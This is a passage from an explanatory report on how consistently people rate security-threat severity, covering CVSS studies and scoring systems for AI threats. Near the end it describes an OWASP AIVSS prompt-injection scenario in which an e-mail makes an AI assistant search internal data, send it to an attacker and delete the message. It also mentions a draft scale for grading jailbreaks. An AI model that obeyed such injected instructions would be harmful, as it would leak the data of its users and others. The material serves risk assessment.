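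The midpoints of the two intervals, 0.50 and 0.38, imply that roughly 38% of the variation in severity ratings comes from differences between the threats and 24% from some assessors rating higher overall than others. The remaining 38% comes from disagreements about particular threats and from slips. Correcting for each assessor's overall level would therefore remove more than a third of the unwanted variation but leave most of it.

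Probability ratings show almost no such drop. The assessors had percentage bands for probability but only a plain scale from 1 to 5 for severity, so the bands may have given them a common starting point. However, personal differences also had little room to show, because so many ratings were at the bottom of the scale.

### Structured descriptions and expertise

Karlzén and colleagues expected the tables to increase agreement, because a reader could see each part of a threat separately, but they found no support for this. The intervals for prose all lie somewhat higher than those for the tables, although they overlap. The overlap does not prove that the formats work equally well, since the same people rated the same threats in both and a paired comparison would have been more sensitive. Assessors using the tables were also no more certain of their ratings and needed no less effort to give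 them.

The result looked different for the three assessors who rated their own expertise highest, at 4.67, 4.67 and 5 out of 5. The average self-rating for the whole group was 2.4. The intervals below are for the consistency of one assessor's severity ratings.

| Description | Three self-rated experts | Eleven others |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 0.282–0.740 | 0.355–0.686 |
| Table | 0.420–0.811 | 0.141–0.449 |

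When tables were used to describe the threats, the experts agreed significantly more than the non-experts (p < 0.05). Karlzén and colleagues call this a strong effect because it appeared in a small sample. They suggest that tables may suit experts and prose non-experts.

Three experts are too few to establish how far security specialists agree in general. They form only three pairs, so replacing one expert would change two of them. The three may also have agreed because they shared training or colleagues. They reported their own expertise, and none of the five hypotheses the researchers set out to test covered the comparison. The evidence that tables helped the experts is weaker still, because their intervals for prose and tables mostly overlap.

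The experts' average severity rating was 3.55 when the threats were described in prose and 4.07 when they were described in tables. A team that treats every threat rated 4 or higher could therefore treat more threats after switching from prose to tables, even if the threats themselves were the same.

### Certainty and higher ratings

After each questionnaire, the assessors rated how certain they were of their answers. On the prose questionnaire, the more certain half gave higher severity ratings on average (the 95% interval for the difference was 0.008 to 1.282 points). Their ratings also appeared to spread further from the middle of the scale, but this difference was not statistically significant.

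One explanation Karlzén and colleagues offer for the link between uncertainty and lower severity ratings is that a high rating is likely to lead to spending on protection, and people who are unsure what something is worth tend to want to spend less on it. The data would also fit the reverse explanation, that thinking a threat is severe makes people feel surer about it.

The evidence linking certainty to higher severity ratings is weak. Two assessors were missing from the certainty data, which left about six people in each half, and the interval barely excludes zero. The link did not appear on the table questionnaire, or for probability on either questionnaire. The result also compares different people, so it does not show that an assessor would raise her rating after learning more about an attack. If the link is real, though, a team that asks its least confident members about unfamiliar attacks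 may get low ratings for reasons unrelated to the harm.

### Rating risk directly or in two parts

A questionnaire can ask directly how large a risk is, or it can ask for severity and probability separately and combine the ratings in a formula. Karlzén and colleagues state that assessors agree more when they rate the two parts separately, citing an earlier experiment at the agency and a study of health risks. The experiment's figures give this claim little support.

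Sommestad, Karlzén and colleagues (2016), in *An empirical test of the perceived relationship between risk and the constituents*, asked ten researchers to rate 105 possible incidents at their own organisation. In one, a thief at a conference takes a USB stick with five years of a scientist's unclassified work. The assessors marked severity on a line from 0 to 10, where the worst incident on the list had to get a 10 and an incident half as harmful had to get a 5. They marked each incident's probability over the next ten years on a line from 0% to 100%.

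One to two weeks later, the same people rated each incident's risk directly, in two ways. They marked how high a priority they would give to eliminating it if that cost nothing, and named the insurance premium they would pay to cover it.

| Question | Correlation between assessors |
|---|---|
| Severity | 0.52 |
| Probability | 0.46 |
| Risk, rated directly | 0.48 |

Agreement about risk (0.48) fell between agreement about severity and agreement about probability, so asking about the two separately brought no clear gain. A fairer comparison would be with agreement about the product of each person's severity and probability ratings, which Sommestad and colleagues did not report. Agreement about the product could be lower than agreement about either part, because assessors tended to give severe incidents low probabilities (the average correlation was −0.37), and multiplying such ratings can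 cancel out the differences between incidents on which assessors agree.

In an invented example, two assessors both give threat X a severity of 8 and threat Y a severity of 2, and both think Y is more likely.

| Assessor | Probability of X | Product for X | Probability of Y | Product for Y | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.80 | 45% | 0.90 | Y |
| 2 | 12% | 0.96 | 40% | 0.80 | X |

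The assessors agree about which threat is more severe and which is more likely, and their estimates are close. But when they multiply severity by likelihood, their scores rank the two threats in opposite orders.

Separate questions about severity and probability also ensure that probability counts, whether or not they improve agreement. Sommestad and colleagues compared assessors' direct risk ratings with their earlier answers about severity and probability. Severity helped to predict the direct rating for all ten assessors, but probability did so for only four, so people who rated risk directly were mostly rating severity a second time. Severity and probability added together explained about half of the variation in the direct ratings, and including their product explained only another 1.5 percentage points on average.

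The second questionnaire also repeated the severity and probability questions for 12 of the incidents, chosen at random. Eight of the ten assessors' answers correlated strongly with their earlier ones, at above 0.767. For the other two, the correlation was not statistically significant. Most assessors matched their own earlier ratings much better than they matched a colleague's, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from lasting differences of opinion rather than momentary carelessness. However, with only 12 incidents and a gap of one or two weeks, assessors may have remembered their earlier answers, and a correlation would miss an assessor who raised all her ratings. The lack of reliable stability in two of the ten professionals' ratings still matters for a company that relies on one system owner.

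### Comparing threats with one another

People often find it easier to say which of two things is larger than to rate either on a scale. *Assessing Information Security Risks using Pairwise Weighting* (Karlzén, Bengtsson and Hallberg, 2017) tested whether comparing incidents would make assessors more consistent. Ten researchers from the agency rated the same 105 incidents on the scales from 0 to 10 and from 0% to 100%. At least a week before or after, they compared each incident with the next, stating how many times more severe or probable one was than the other.

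The researchers measured agreement with Cronbach's alpha, which equals the average-rating ICC for consistency. (It differs from Krippendorff's alpha.) With k assessors, the corresponding figure for one assessor is:

One-assessor ICC = alpha ÷ [k − (k − 1) × alpha]

For direct ratings of severity, this gives 0.908 ÷ (10 − 9 × 0.908) = 0.50.

| Rating | Direct, ten assessors | Direct, one assessor | Comparisons, ten assessors | Comparisons, one assessor |
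|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.908 | 0.50 | 0.415 | 0.07 |
| Probability | 0.861 | 0.38 | 0.805 | 0.29 |

Agreement about severity almost disappeared when assessors compared incidents with one another. Comparing also took about 16 minutes longer and required more mental effort. Karlzén and colleagues do not recommend the method in this form, but the design made it especially vulnerable to error. The 104 comparisons formed a single chain, and the researchers multiplied the answers along it to calculate each incident's severity relative to the first. If an assessor answered "3 times" where she meant "1", every later incident was scored three times as severe as she intended. Extra comparisons would have exposed such errors, but comparing every pair of 105 incidents would take 5,460 judgements. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against a chain of single comparisons than against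 using shorter lists and comparing each threat with several others.

The figure of 0.50 for direct ratings of severity is close to the correlation of 0.52 in the 2016 experiment and to the middle of the 2018 interval for prose. Alpha for severity was 0.929 in the first half of the questionnaire and 0.881 in the second, so the questionnaire's length did little harm. Karlzén and colleagues also found no clear relationship between expertise and agreement, which is another reason for caution about the three experts in 2018.

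The three results are not fully independent. All the participants came from one agency, some may have taken part more than once, and two of the experiments used the same incidents. Sommestad et al. had also tested incidents on similar colleagues beforehand, checking the spread of the answers and how well the assessors agreed. If they dropped or reworded incidents that caused disagreement, the figures from 2016 and 2017 overstate how well people agree about threats that have not been screened this way.

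### Ratings of AI systems since 2024

A more recent experiment found much higher agreement, but with a different kind of rating. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, studied threats to AP2, Google's protocol that lets shopping agents built on large language models pay on a user's behalf. Eight assessors from universities and industry worked independently. All eight rated five threats, and four of them rated each of another 20.

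The assessors answered 21 narrow questions about each threat, 11 from CVSS and ten about features of AI agents, such as whether several agents interact. They did not choose a severity level themselves. The researchers used the answers to calculate a score from 0 to 10 and placed it in a band such as "Medium" (4.0 to 6.9) or "High" (7.0 to 8.9). Two assessors' answers about the same threat led to the same band 92.3% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.802, with a wide interval of 0.520 to 0.978.

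Assessors can agree on a band while disagreeing about the answers. Each answer to a question about agents is worth 0, 0.5 or 1, and moving one answer from 0 to 1 raises the score by about 0.485. If one assessor answered 0 to five of these questions and another answered 1, their scores could be about 4.2 and 6.6, which are both "Medium". Aviv and colleagues report agreement only for the bands, so it is unclear how often this happened. Their score also includes how easy the attack is, whereas the Swedish assessors rated only harm. The threats, scales and coefficients differ too, so the higher agreement cannot be attributed to the narrow questions.

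Direct ratings of harm from AI systems can produce far less agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated the possible harm from AI-generated answers about mental health. The ICC for one assessor was 0.186 for severity (interval 0.102 to 0.272) and 0.161 for likelihood. The researchers attribute the disagreement to the experts' different clinical principles, not to careless reading of a shared standard. The experts were not rating security threats, and three is a small sample, as it was in the Swedish study. Still, the study shows that assessors can disagree about what counts as harm even when they read the same text.

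Assessors also disagree somewhat when they follow detailed rules. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors used a written rubric to rate the strength of security controls, not the severity of threats, from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 60% of 30 cases and were within one level in 96.7%. Many of the differences arose where documents described a safeguard but there was no inspectable evidence that it was in force. Other new methods have not been tested in this way. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026), for example, introduces an explicit decision rule to make analysts' ratings of attacks on cars more consistent, but leaves measuring consistency to future work.

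### How far the Swedish results apply to machine learning

The 2018 experiment covered threats to payment software, and none of its materials concerned machine learning. The examples from the two earlier experiments involve viruses, stolen devices and disloyal employees. The figures are therefore not estimates of how well assessors would agree about model theft or poisoned training data.

The finding about personal starting points is the most likely to carry over to machine learning, because it depends more on the people and the scale than on the type of threat. An owner who tends to choose "High" for a stolen password file will probably tend to choose it for a stolen model. FRAME's severity questions do nothing to prevent this, because they name five levels without describing them.

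Specialists could easily agree less when they rate threats to machine learning. Karlzén and colleagues suspected that general knowledge helps less when threats are very specific, and many attacks on machine learning are both specific and unfamiliar. Also, all the consequences in their scenario fell on one company, whereas someone rating machine-learning threats may have to weigh a patient's leaked record against an owner's copied model.

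Unlike the Swedish assessors, who had to imagine a fictional company from a written description, a real system owner knows what her model does and who depends on it. Her ratings should therefore be better informed, but they will not necessarily be closer to a colleague's. The colleague may know a different part of the business, and outside an experiment they would not both be given the same description.

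## Do the fixed questions of CVSS make ratings consistent?

The fixed questions of CVSS do not reliably make ratings consistent. CVSS replaces the bare scale that the Swedish assessors used with narrow questions about a software flaw, so nobody has to decide what "High" means overall. But when regular users of CVSS answered some of these questions about common flaws, their answers split almost evenly. Many of those who scored the same flaws again nine months later put them in a different severity band. The most detailed study did not compare answers to the questions about impact, which are the closest to a severity rating.

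### From one broad question to eight narrow ones

Version 3.1 of CVSS has eight questions, called metrics, in its core Base group.

| Metric | What the assessor decides | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | How close the attacker must get to the flawed system | Network, Adjacent, Local, Physical |
| Attack Complexity | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker cannot control | Low, High |
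| Privileges Required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None, Low, High |
| User Interaction | Whether another person has to take part | None, Required |
| Scope | Whether the harm spreads beyond the flawed component's own security boundary | Unchanged, Changed |
| Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability (three metrics) | How badly the attack damages each property | None, Low, High |

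Each answer has a fixed number. If Scope is "Unchanged", the score is calculated as follows:

Exploitability = 8.22 × Attack Vector × Attack Complexity × Privileges Required × User Interaction

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − Confidentiality) × (1 − Integrity) × (1 − Availability)]

Base score = exploitability + impact, rounded up to one decimal place

The total cannot exceed 10, and a flaw with no impact scores 0. The part in square brackets has the same form as the corrected version of FRAME's impact formula.

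For example, an Android banking app failed to check servers' certificates, so an attacker could intercept its connections. The answers "Network", "High" complexity, no privileges and no user interaction give 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.22. "High" for confidentiality and integrity and "None" for availability give 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44) = 5.18. The two results add up to a score of 7.4. If Scope is "Changed", a slightly different formula applies, which usually gives a higher score.

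CVSS scores up to 3.9 are rated "Low", those from 4.0 to 6.9 "Medium", those from 7.0 to 8.9 "High", and anything higher "Critical". Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues (2020) point out in *Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments* that the payment-card industry's rules require merchants to remove flaws that score above 4.

The organisation that maintains a product, or a third party acting for it, usually produces the Base score, according to FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*. Many people therefore score flaws, and FIRST states that scoring "is intended to be agnostic to the individual and their organization".

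The CVSS formula makes ratings partly consistent, because two people who give the same eight answers always get the same score. The numbers in the formula still come from judgement. NIST (2022) tested whether the version 3 formula captures the opinions of the experts who maintain CVSS, not whether it measures harm. Experiments are needed to find out whether people give the same answers.

### Two tests against reference scores

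In *An expert-based investigation of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2015), Holm and Afridi asked 384 people to score flaws with version 2 of CVSS. Each participant scored three flaws given to everyone and seven random ones from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which publishes a CVSS score for each flaw it lists. According to Wunder and colleagues, 38% of the participants' scores fell in a different severity band from the NVD's.

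Allodi and colleagues asked 73 people to score 30 flaws: 35 computer science students without security training, 19 students with it, and 19 security professionals with a median of six years' experience. None had scored flaws with version 3 before. After an introductory seminar, participants had 90 minutes to answer seven of the eight questions about each flaw from a short description. The researchers left out the eighth, Scope, because even the experts who designed CVSS found its correct value hard to identify. They compared the participants' answers with those of FIRST's expert group.

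On some questions, participants gave the wrong answer in 30% to 60% of cases, depending on the group. Most wrong answers were off by only one step on the scale, and the resulting scores were usually close to the experts'. The table shows how much wrong answers can change a score, using a flaw in a Windows program for fax cover pages. It gives the answers of one randomly chosen participant from each group, with scores calculated assuming that Scope is "Unchanged".

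| Assessor | Answers that differ from the experts' | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FIRST's expert group | – | 7.8 (High) |
| Student with security training | Privileges Required | 7.3 (High) |
| Professional | User Interaction | 8.4 (High) |
| Student without security training | All seven | 5.0 (Medium) |

The student who got all seven answers wrong reported being confident in them.

Security training helped most with the impact questions. For confidentiality, integrity and availability, trained students' odds of error were 0.36 to 0.46 times those of untrained students, and professionals' odds were similar. The professionals did clearly better than the trained students only on User Interaction.

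Both experiments measured assessors' accuracy against a reference, not their agreement with each other. The references are themselves opinions, although the ones from FIRST's group come from people who know the rules well.

### 196 users, eight flaws and three disputed questions

Wunder and colleagues directly measured agreement among 196 people who were using CVSS 3.1 at the time. Participants had worked with CVSS for 6.5 years on average, and half rated their expertise in version 3.1 as advanced or expert.

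The researchers first discussed CVSS with three experienced assessors and surveyed another 18. These experts said that Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope often caused arguments, so the main study concentrated on them. The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups, and each group scored four flaws with the online calculator.

- The 97 people in one group scored two cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker run code in the browsers of a website's visitors. They also scored an SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker slip commands into a database, and a server that reveals which software version it runs.
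- The 99 people in the other group scored flaws in Adobe Acrobat and Google Chrome that let a malicious PDF run an attacker's code. They also scored the flaw in the banking app and a router without a protective setting called the HTTPOnly flag.

Wunder and colleagues call the server and router flaws security deficiencies, meaning weaknesses that can help an attacker but do no damage alone. The table covers the other six flaws. The reference answers follow FIRST's published examples.

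| Flaw | Metric | Reference answer | Participants' answers | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Chrome | Attack Vector | Network | About 70% Network, 30% Local | 0.33 |
| Adobe Acrobat | Attack Vector | Local | About 60% Local, 40% Network | 0.21 |
| Banking app | Attack Vector | Network | About 60% Network, nearly 30% Adjacent | 0.75 |
| Reflected cross-site scripting | User Interaction | Required | 76% Required | 0.25 |
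| Stored cross-site scripting | User Interaction | Required | 58% Required | 0.02 |
| All except the banking app | Scope | Changed for cross-site scripting, Unchanged for the rest | About 60% Unchanged, 40% Changed | 0.04–0.08 |

The two kinds of cross-site scripting show how a narrow question can still be ambiguous. In the reflected kind, the victim has to click on a malicious link, which is plainly an interaction. In the stored kind, the code is already on the website and runs when somebody visits the page. FIRST counts the visit as an interaction in its examples, but many participants did not.

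The PDF flaws caused a similar problem. The file usually arrives over a network but does its damage on the victim's computer. FIRST's guidance gives "Network" for Chrome but "Local" for Acrobat, because another program receives the file and passes it to Acrobat. Wunder and colleagues found this guidance spread across several documents. One of these documents also recommends "Network" if the victim could load the file from either a network or a local disk, which makes the case for "Local" less clear.

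Participants split roughly the same way on Scope for all five flaws, although the correct answer differed between them. The majority was therefore right about three flaws and wrong about the two cross-site scripting flaws. Participants called the metric confusing, and one wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." The comparison is nearly accurate, because with a 60/40 split, two randomly chosen participants give the same answer 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 50% for coin tosses.

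### Similar splits, different coefficients

About 60% of participants chose the most popular answer for both Acrobat and the banking app, yet Finn's coefficient is 0.21 for Acrobat and 0.75 for the banking app. For Chrome, it is only 0.33, although the answers were, if anything, more concentrated. These values differ because the coefficient depends on how far apart the answers are.

Finn's coefficient compares the actual variance of the answers with the variance of random answers. Attack Vector has four ordered answers, so the variance of random answers is (4² − 1) ÷ 12 = 1.25. Suppose that 60% of people choose one answer and 40% choose another.

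- If the two answers are neighbours, like "Network" and "Adjacent", the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 × 1² = 0.24, and the coefficient is 1 − 0.24 ÷ 1.25 = 0.81.
- If they are two steps apart, like "Network" and "Local", the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 × 2² = 0.96, and the coefficient is 1 − 0.96 ÷ 1.25 = 0.23.

The banking app's coefficient is a little below 0.81 because roughly a tenth of the participants chose neither "Network" nor "Adjacent".

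User Interaction and Scope have only two possible answers, so random answers would have a variance of 0.25. The same 60/40 split has a variance of 0.24, which gives a coefficient of 1 − 0.24 ÷ 0.25 = 0.04. Wunder and colleagues acknowledge that the coefficient assumes evenly spaced answers, and they call the answers about the banking app noticeably inconsistent despite a coefficient of 0.75.

### How one disputed answer changes the score

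The distance between two answers poorly predicts their effect on the severity band. The scores below use the reference answers for every metric except the disputed one.

| Flaw | Change in one answer | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking app | Attack Vector from Network to Adjacent | 7.4 (High) | 6.8 (Medium) |
| Google Chrome | Attack Vector from Network to Local | 8.8 (High) | 7.8 (High) |
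| Google Chrome | Scope from Unchanged to Changed | 8.8 (High) | 9.6 (Critical) |
| SQL injection | Scope from Unchanged to Changed | 7.2 (High) | 9.1 (Critical) |
| Reflected cross-site scripting | User Interaction from Required to None | 6.1 (Medium) | 7.2 (High) |
| Stored cross-site scripting | User Interaction from Required to None | 5.4 (Medium) | 6.4 (Medium) |

The disagreement about the banking app has the highest coefficient in the study and moves the flaw into a lower band. The disagreement about Chrome's Attack Vector has a much lower coefficient but leaves the flaw in the same band. A team that acts on bands would care more about the disagreement over the banking app.

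Disagreements can also cancel out. For stored cross-site scripting, "Required" with "Changed" gives 5.4, and so does "None" with "Unchanged". Two assessors who split this way would report the same score and probably never discover that they had understood the flaw differently. The bands for shopping agents could hide disagreement in the same way.

### The same people, nine months later

Wunder and colleagues invited the 115 participants who had agreed to further contact to a second survey, and 59 took part. Each rescored two flaws from the first survey and scored two new ones, included as distractors. The table shows how many people put each rescored flaw in the same severity band as before.

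| Flaw | People | Same band | Lower band | Higher band | Share who changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server revealing its software version | 32 | 21 | 5 | 6 | 34% |
| Stored cross-site scripting | 32 | 19 | 5 | 8 | 41% |
| Adobe Acrobat | 27 | 15 | 6 | 6 | 44% |
| Router without the HTTPOnly flag | 27 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 56% |

The paper's headline figure is that 68% of the 59 participants, or about 40 people, changed at least one of the two severity ratings they repeated. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 changed, or 43%, so about 11 people must have changed both ratings and 29 only one. The 43% figure better describes how often a single rating changes.

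The changes seem to have been spread across the group rather than concentrated in a few careless people. If everyone had been equally likely to change their rating of a given flaw, and changing one rating had been unrelated to changing the other, about 68% of people would have changed at least one rating, which is what happened. The group did not become stricter or more lenient overall, since 27 ratings rose and 24 fell. Individuals may still have had good reasons for a change, such as having learned more about the type of flaw in the meantime.

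These rates probably overstate how often people change their minds about an ordinary flaw. For the repeat, the researchers picked stored cross-site scripting over the reflected kind, and the Acrobat flaw over the Chrome one, because participants had disagreed more about them. The other two cases were security deficiencies, which CVSS handles poorly. The participants were also volunteers, and a small change can move a score near the edge of a severity band into the next band.

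Even so, the result matters for any team that treats a CVSS score as a fixed property of a flaw. Most of the Swedish assessors' repeated severity ratings matched their earlier ones well, but they repeated them after only a week or two, compared with nine months for CVSS. The two results therefore do not show that a bare scale is more stable than CVSS.

### What predicted correct answers

Participants answered an average of 2.7 of five disputed questions correctly in the group with the cross-site scripting flaws, and 3.2 of five in the other group. All five questions in the first group had two possible answers, so random guessing would have averaged 2.5.

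Wunder and colleagues looked for what distinguished the better assessors using a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Assessors who scored higher on a seven-question quiz about the rules in CVSS's official documents tended to give more correct answers, as did those who habitually consulted the documents during assessments.

Several factors that an employer might rely on showed no significant effect:

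- years of work with CVSS
- self-rated expertise
- self-rated knowledge of the documents
- attendance at FIRST's training courses

The result for training is weak evidence, because only 11 of the 196 participants had taken the course on version 3.1 and 13 the one on version 3.0. All the factors together explained about 12% of the variation in correct answers, or 6.5% after adjustment for the number of factors. (For one further factor, whether people thought that users should adapt the Base score to their own environment, the paper's text and table give opposite directions.)

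Allodi and colleagues found that more experienced professionals made fewer errors, which appears to conflict with Wunder and colleagues' result for experience. However, the effect was significant for only two of the seven questions, User Interaction and Privileges Required, and it came from the few professionals who described their background. Those professionals were also new to version 3, whereas Wunder and colleagues' participants already used CVSS at work. General experience may help people learn the system but not help them resolve the ambiguities that remain afterwards.

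The regression suggests that consulting the documentation makes ratings more accurate, but people rarely read it. About 30% of participants had never consulted it, and around half had last done so months or years earlier. The median assessment took five minutes, which leaves little time to look up a rule. Participants who consult the documentation may also be more careful in general, so making everyone consult it might raise accuracy less than the regression implies.

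### Choosing answers to reach a score

Narrow questions are meant to stop assessors from starting with an overall impression. At least one participant started with one anyway, and wrote that they had forced a "Low" score "by arbitrarily selecting Physical attack vector".

The comment concerned the security deficiencies, which some participants thought scored too high with the ordinary answers. With the NVD's answers, the server that reveals its software version scores 5.3 and the router without the HTTPOnly flag scores 6.1. Changing the attack vector from "Network" to "Physical" lowers these scores to 2.4 and 3.7. Both weaknesses would then drop from "Medium" to "Low" and fall below the payment-card industry's threshold of 4, even though neither requires physical access to exploit.

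Under CVSS's rules, a weakness that causes no damage by itself should score 0. Only 9.2% of participants gave the server that score, and only 7.1% gave it to the router. Another participant recognised that the rule would give the server a 0 but thought this did not represent its severity. Participants who felt this way had to choose between answering the questions honestly and reaching a score that seemed right to them.

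The study does not show how common this is, because participants did not have to mention it. It would be hard to detect from the scores alone. If several assessors adjusted their answers to match a shared impression, their scores would agree for a reason unrelated to the questions. The full set of answers would make the adjustment easier to detect, because a reviewer could ask why an assessor marked a flaw in a web server as requiring physical access.

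The vast majority of participants agreed that CVSS scores depend on who calculates them, but three quarters still considered the system useful for managing flaws. One said, "While I like CVSS for the questions it asks, I dislike the scoring."

### Missing evidence on impact

Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose metrics that experts had called problematic, so their figures do not estimate agreement on CVSS as a whole. People might agree well on other metrics. The short written descriptions may also have lowered agreement, since assessors at work usually know more about a flaw.

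The researchers did not report agreement on confidentiality, integrity or availability because these ratings depend too much on context, such as how an organisation has installed the software and what data it holds. Supplying that context would have required much longer descriptions. Omitting these metrics is a sensible way to isolate confusion about the rules, but they are the ones that most resemble the severity questions in FRAME.

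Participants' comments suggest that agreement on these metrics would have been poor with short descriptions. They complained about missing context 67 times for the three impact metrics and 54 times for the other five metrics combined. One expert in the earlier survey could not tell which data a flaw put at risk. An assessor without that information has to imagine the data, as the assessors of the bank's fraud detector imagined a victim and a time period.

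Quiz participants also interpreted Availability differently. According to the documents, it covers whether the affected service keeps running, not whether people can access its data. Of the 196 participants, 74 chose that answer, while 112 chose one that included access to the data. If an attacker deletes files but leaves the server running, the two interpretations lead to different answers.

Disagreements about impact can also change scores substantially. Raising the confidentiality impact of the stored cross-site scripting flaw from "Low" to "High" increases its score from 5.4 to 7.6, more than twice the effect of changing User Interaction. If the other six metrics keep their reference answers, the flaw stays in the "Medium" band whatever the answers for User Interaction and Scope. Yet 13 of 32 people changed its band between surveys, so they probably also differed from the reference answers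 on other metrics, possibly including impact.

Allodi and colleagues' experiment is more informative here because it included all three impact metrics and showed that security training reduced errors on them. But to be right, participants only had to match the expert group's reading of a short description. Someone rating a threat to a particular hospital or bank has to judge the consequences for that organisation, and may have no expert answer to compare with.

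### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST released CVSS 4.0 on 1 November 2023, according to NIST's *NVD CVSS v4.0 Official Support*. Two changes in this version address disputes that Wunder and colleagues observed.

*Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*, FIRST's overview of the new version, lists Scope as retired. Assessors now rate confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any subsequent systems affected. These ratings replace a single label for a boundary that many assessors did not understand.

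However, they still have to locate the boundary. In a post on the XWiki software project's forum, *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*, a developer describes struggling with the new metrics. FIRST's guide treats the browser as a subsequent system in cross-site scripting, but the developer could not see how an attack on one web application would harm the browser itself. This is one person's difficulty, but it concerns the same type of flaw that divided users over Scope.

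User Interaction now has three answers: "None", "Passive" and "Active". *CVSSv4 is Coming*, from the security company Tenable, describes passive interactions as typically involuntary, such as a routine login, and active ones as intentional, such as switching off a security feature. A visit to a page with stored malicious code fits "Passive" fairly well, so people who disagreed about whether it counted as an interaction now have a middle option. But assessors could also disagree about whether an interaction is "Passive" or "Active".

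Wunder and colleagues' participants used version 3.1, so their results cannot show whether these changes improve consistency. Aviv and colleagues' high agreement on threats to shopping agents is at best indirect evidence. They used 11 CVSS questions, the same number as in the Base group of version 4.0, but the bands they compared also depended on ten other questions. A better test would have separate groups rate the same flaws, one group per version, and compare their answers as well as their scores.

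Switching CVSS versions can also change a score, even when raters agree. *CVSS V4.0*, a guide from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a flaw in Node.js, a program for running web software, that scores 7.3 in version 3.1 and 5.4 in version 4.0. A team that compares an old score with a new one could mistake a change in the formula and questions for a change in severity.

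## Do different scoring systems give the same machine-learning threat the same severity?

Different scoring systems often give the same machine-learning threat different severities because their questions differ. Replacing CVSS 3.1 with 4.0 changed the score of the Node.js flaw by almost two points, and scores from unrelated systems can differ by more. But some of the apparent disagreement comes from the people or language models that answer the questions, and most published comparisons cannot separate their effect from that of the scoring systems.

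### One e-mail attack, four sets of questions

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) extends CVSS to AI agents, which are systems that plan and act through software tools. It describes a prompt injection attack in which an attacker sends an e-mail to an inbox that an AI assistant manages. Instructions in the e-mail make the assistant search the inbox and other internal sources for sensitive information, send it to the attacker, and delete the original message.

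The table uses invented answers for this attack and counts only the leak, not the deletion.

| System | What the assessor judges | Invented answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0 | How the attack reaches the system, what it requires, and the damage to this and other systems | Network, easy, no privileges, no user interaction, high loss of confidentiality | 8.7 (High) |
| DREAD | Damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, each out of 10 | 8, 5, 8, 2, 8 | 6.2 out of 10 |
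| OWASP Risk Rating | Eight factors for likelihood, such as the attacker's motive, and four kinds of business harm | High likelihood; harms of 3, 4, 5 and 5 | High |
| AIVSS 0.8 | The CVSS questions, ten features of the agent, the maturity of the exploit and the strength of defences | 4.5 of 10 points for the agent, a working exploit, no defences | 9.3 (Critical) |

The number of victims affects the score in DREAD and the OWASP Risk Rating but not in CVSS, which has no question about it. The leak affects one mailbox, so DREAD's category for affected users lowers its average score. The OWASP Risk Rating counts the people whose data leaks, which could be hundreds if the mailbox belongs to a personnel manager.

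Unpredictable behaviour can move DREAD and AIVSS scores in opposite directions. If the assistant obeys the hidden instructions only one time in three, a DREAD assessor would lower the rating for reproducibility, which lowers the overall score, while an AIVSS assessor would raise the score by giving the agent more points for unpredictability.

The OWASP rating could also be higher or lower than the CVSS rating for the same attack. If the leak significantly reduced the firm's profit (7) and damaged its brand (9), the average harm would rise from 4.25 to 6.5 and the overall severity from High to Critical. If few attackers had a motive, the likelihood could fall to medium and, with the original harms, the overall severity would be Medium. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 198 works on attacks and defences, classifies threats by the scenarios in which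 they arise as well as by severity. Classifying by scenario is useful because an assistant that can read outside e-mail and reach internal files faces a threat that a simple chatbot may not.

Microsoft, which created DREAD, moved away from it in the late 2000s. The usual explanation is the subjectivity that Mauri and Damiani mention. Two engineers could agree about an attack and still argue over whether its damage was a 6 or an 8, and rating discoverability meant guessing what attackers would find.

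Newer systems define severity in still other ways. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a draft scale from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Assessors rate four things from 0 to 3: how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how widely it applies, how easy it is to deploy, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic could lead to a lot of damage but may still score 0 for added capability, because attackers can already buy that service. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

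### How AIVSS extends CVSS

Huang (2026) announced AIVSS v0.8, which appears to be the latest version, on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The assessor starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and then rates ten features of the agent. The last column gives the invented ratings for the e-mail assistant.

| Feature | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | E-mail assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
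| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in non-critical or test settings | Acts alone in live or critical systems | 1 |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can read and write within tight limits | Broad and powerful | 0.5 |
| Natural language | Structured inputs only | Used for questions and retrieval | Directly drives actions | 1 |
| Context | None | Narrow signals | Broad signals drive decisions | 0.5 |
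| Unpredictability | Deterministic | Limited, with strict guardrails | High, with weak guardrails | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 |
| Memory | None | Within a session | Across sessions | 0.5 |
| Identity | Fixed | Limited changes | Takes on roles as it runs | 0 |
| Other agents | None | One or two known agents | Complex coordination | 0 |
| Self-modification | None | Its own prompts or settings | Its tools, control flow or code | 0 |

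The ratings add up to 4.5. Two formulas turn them into a score:

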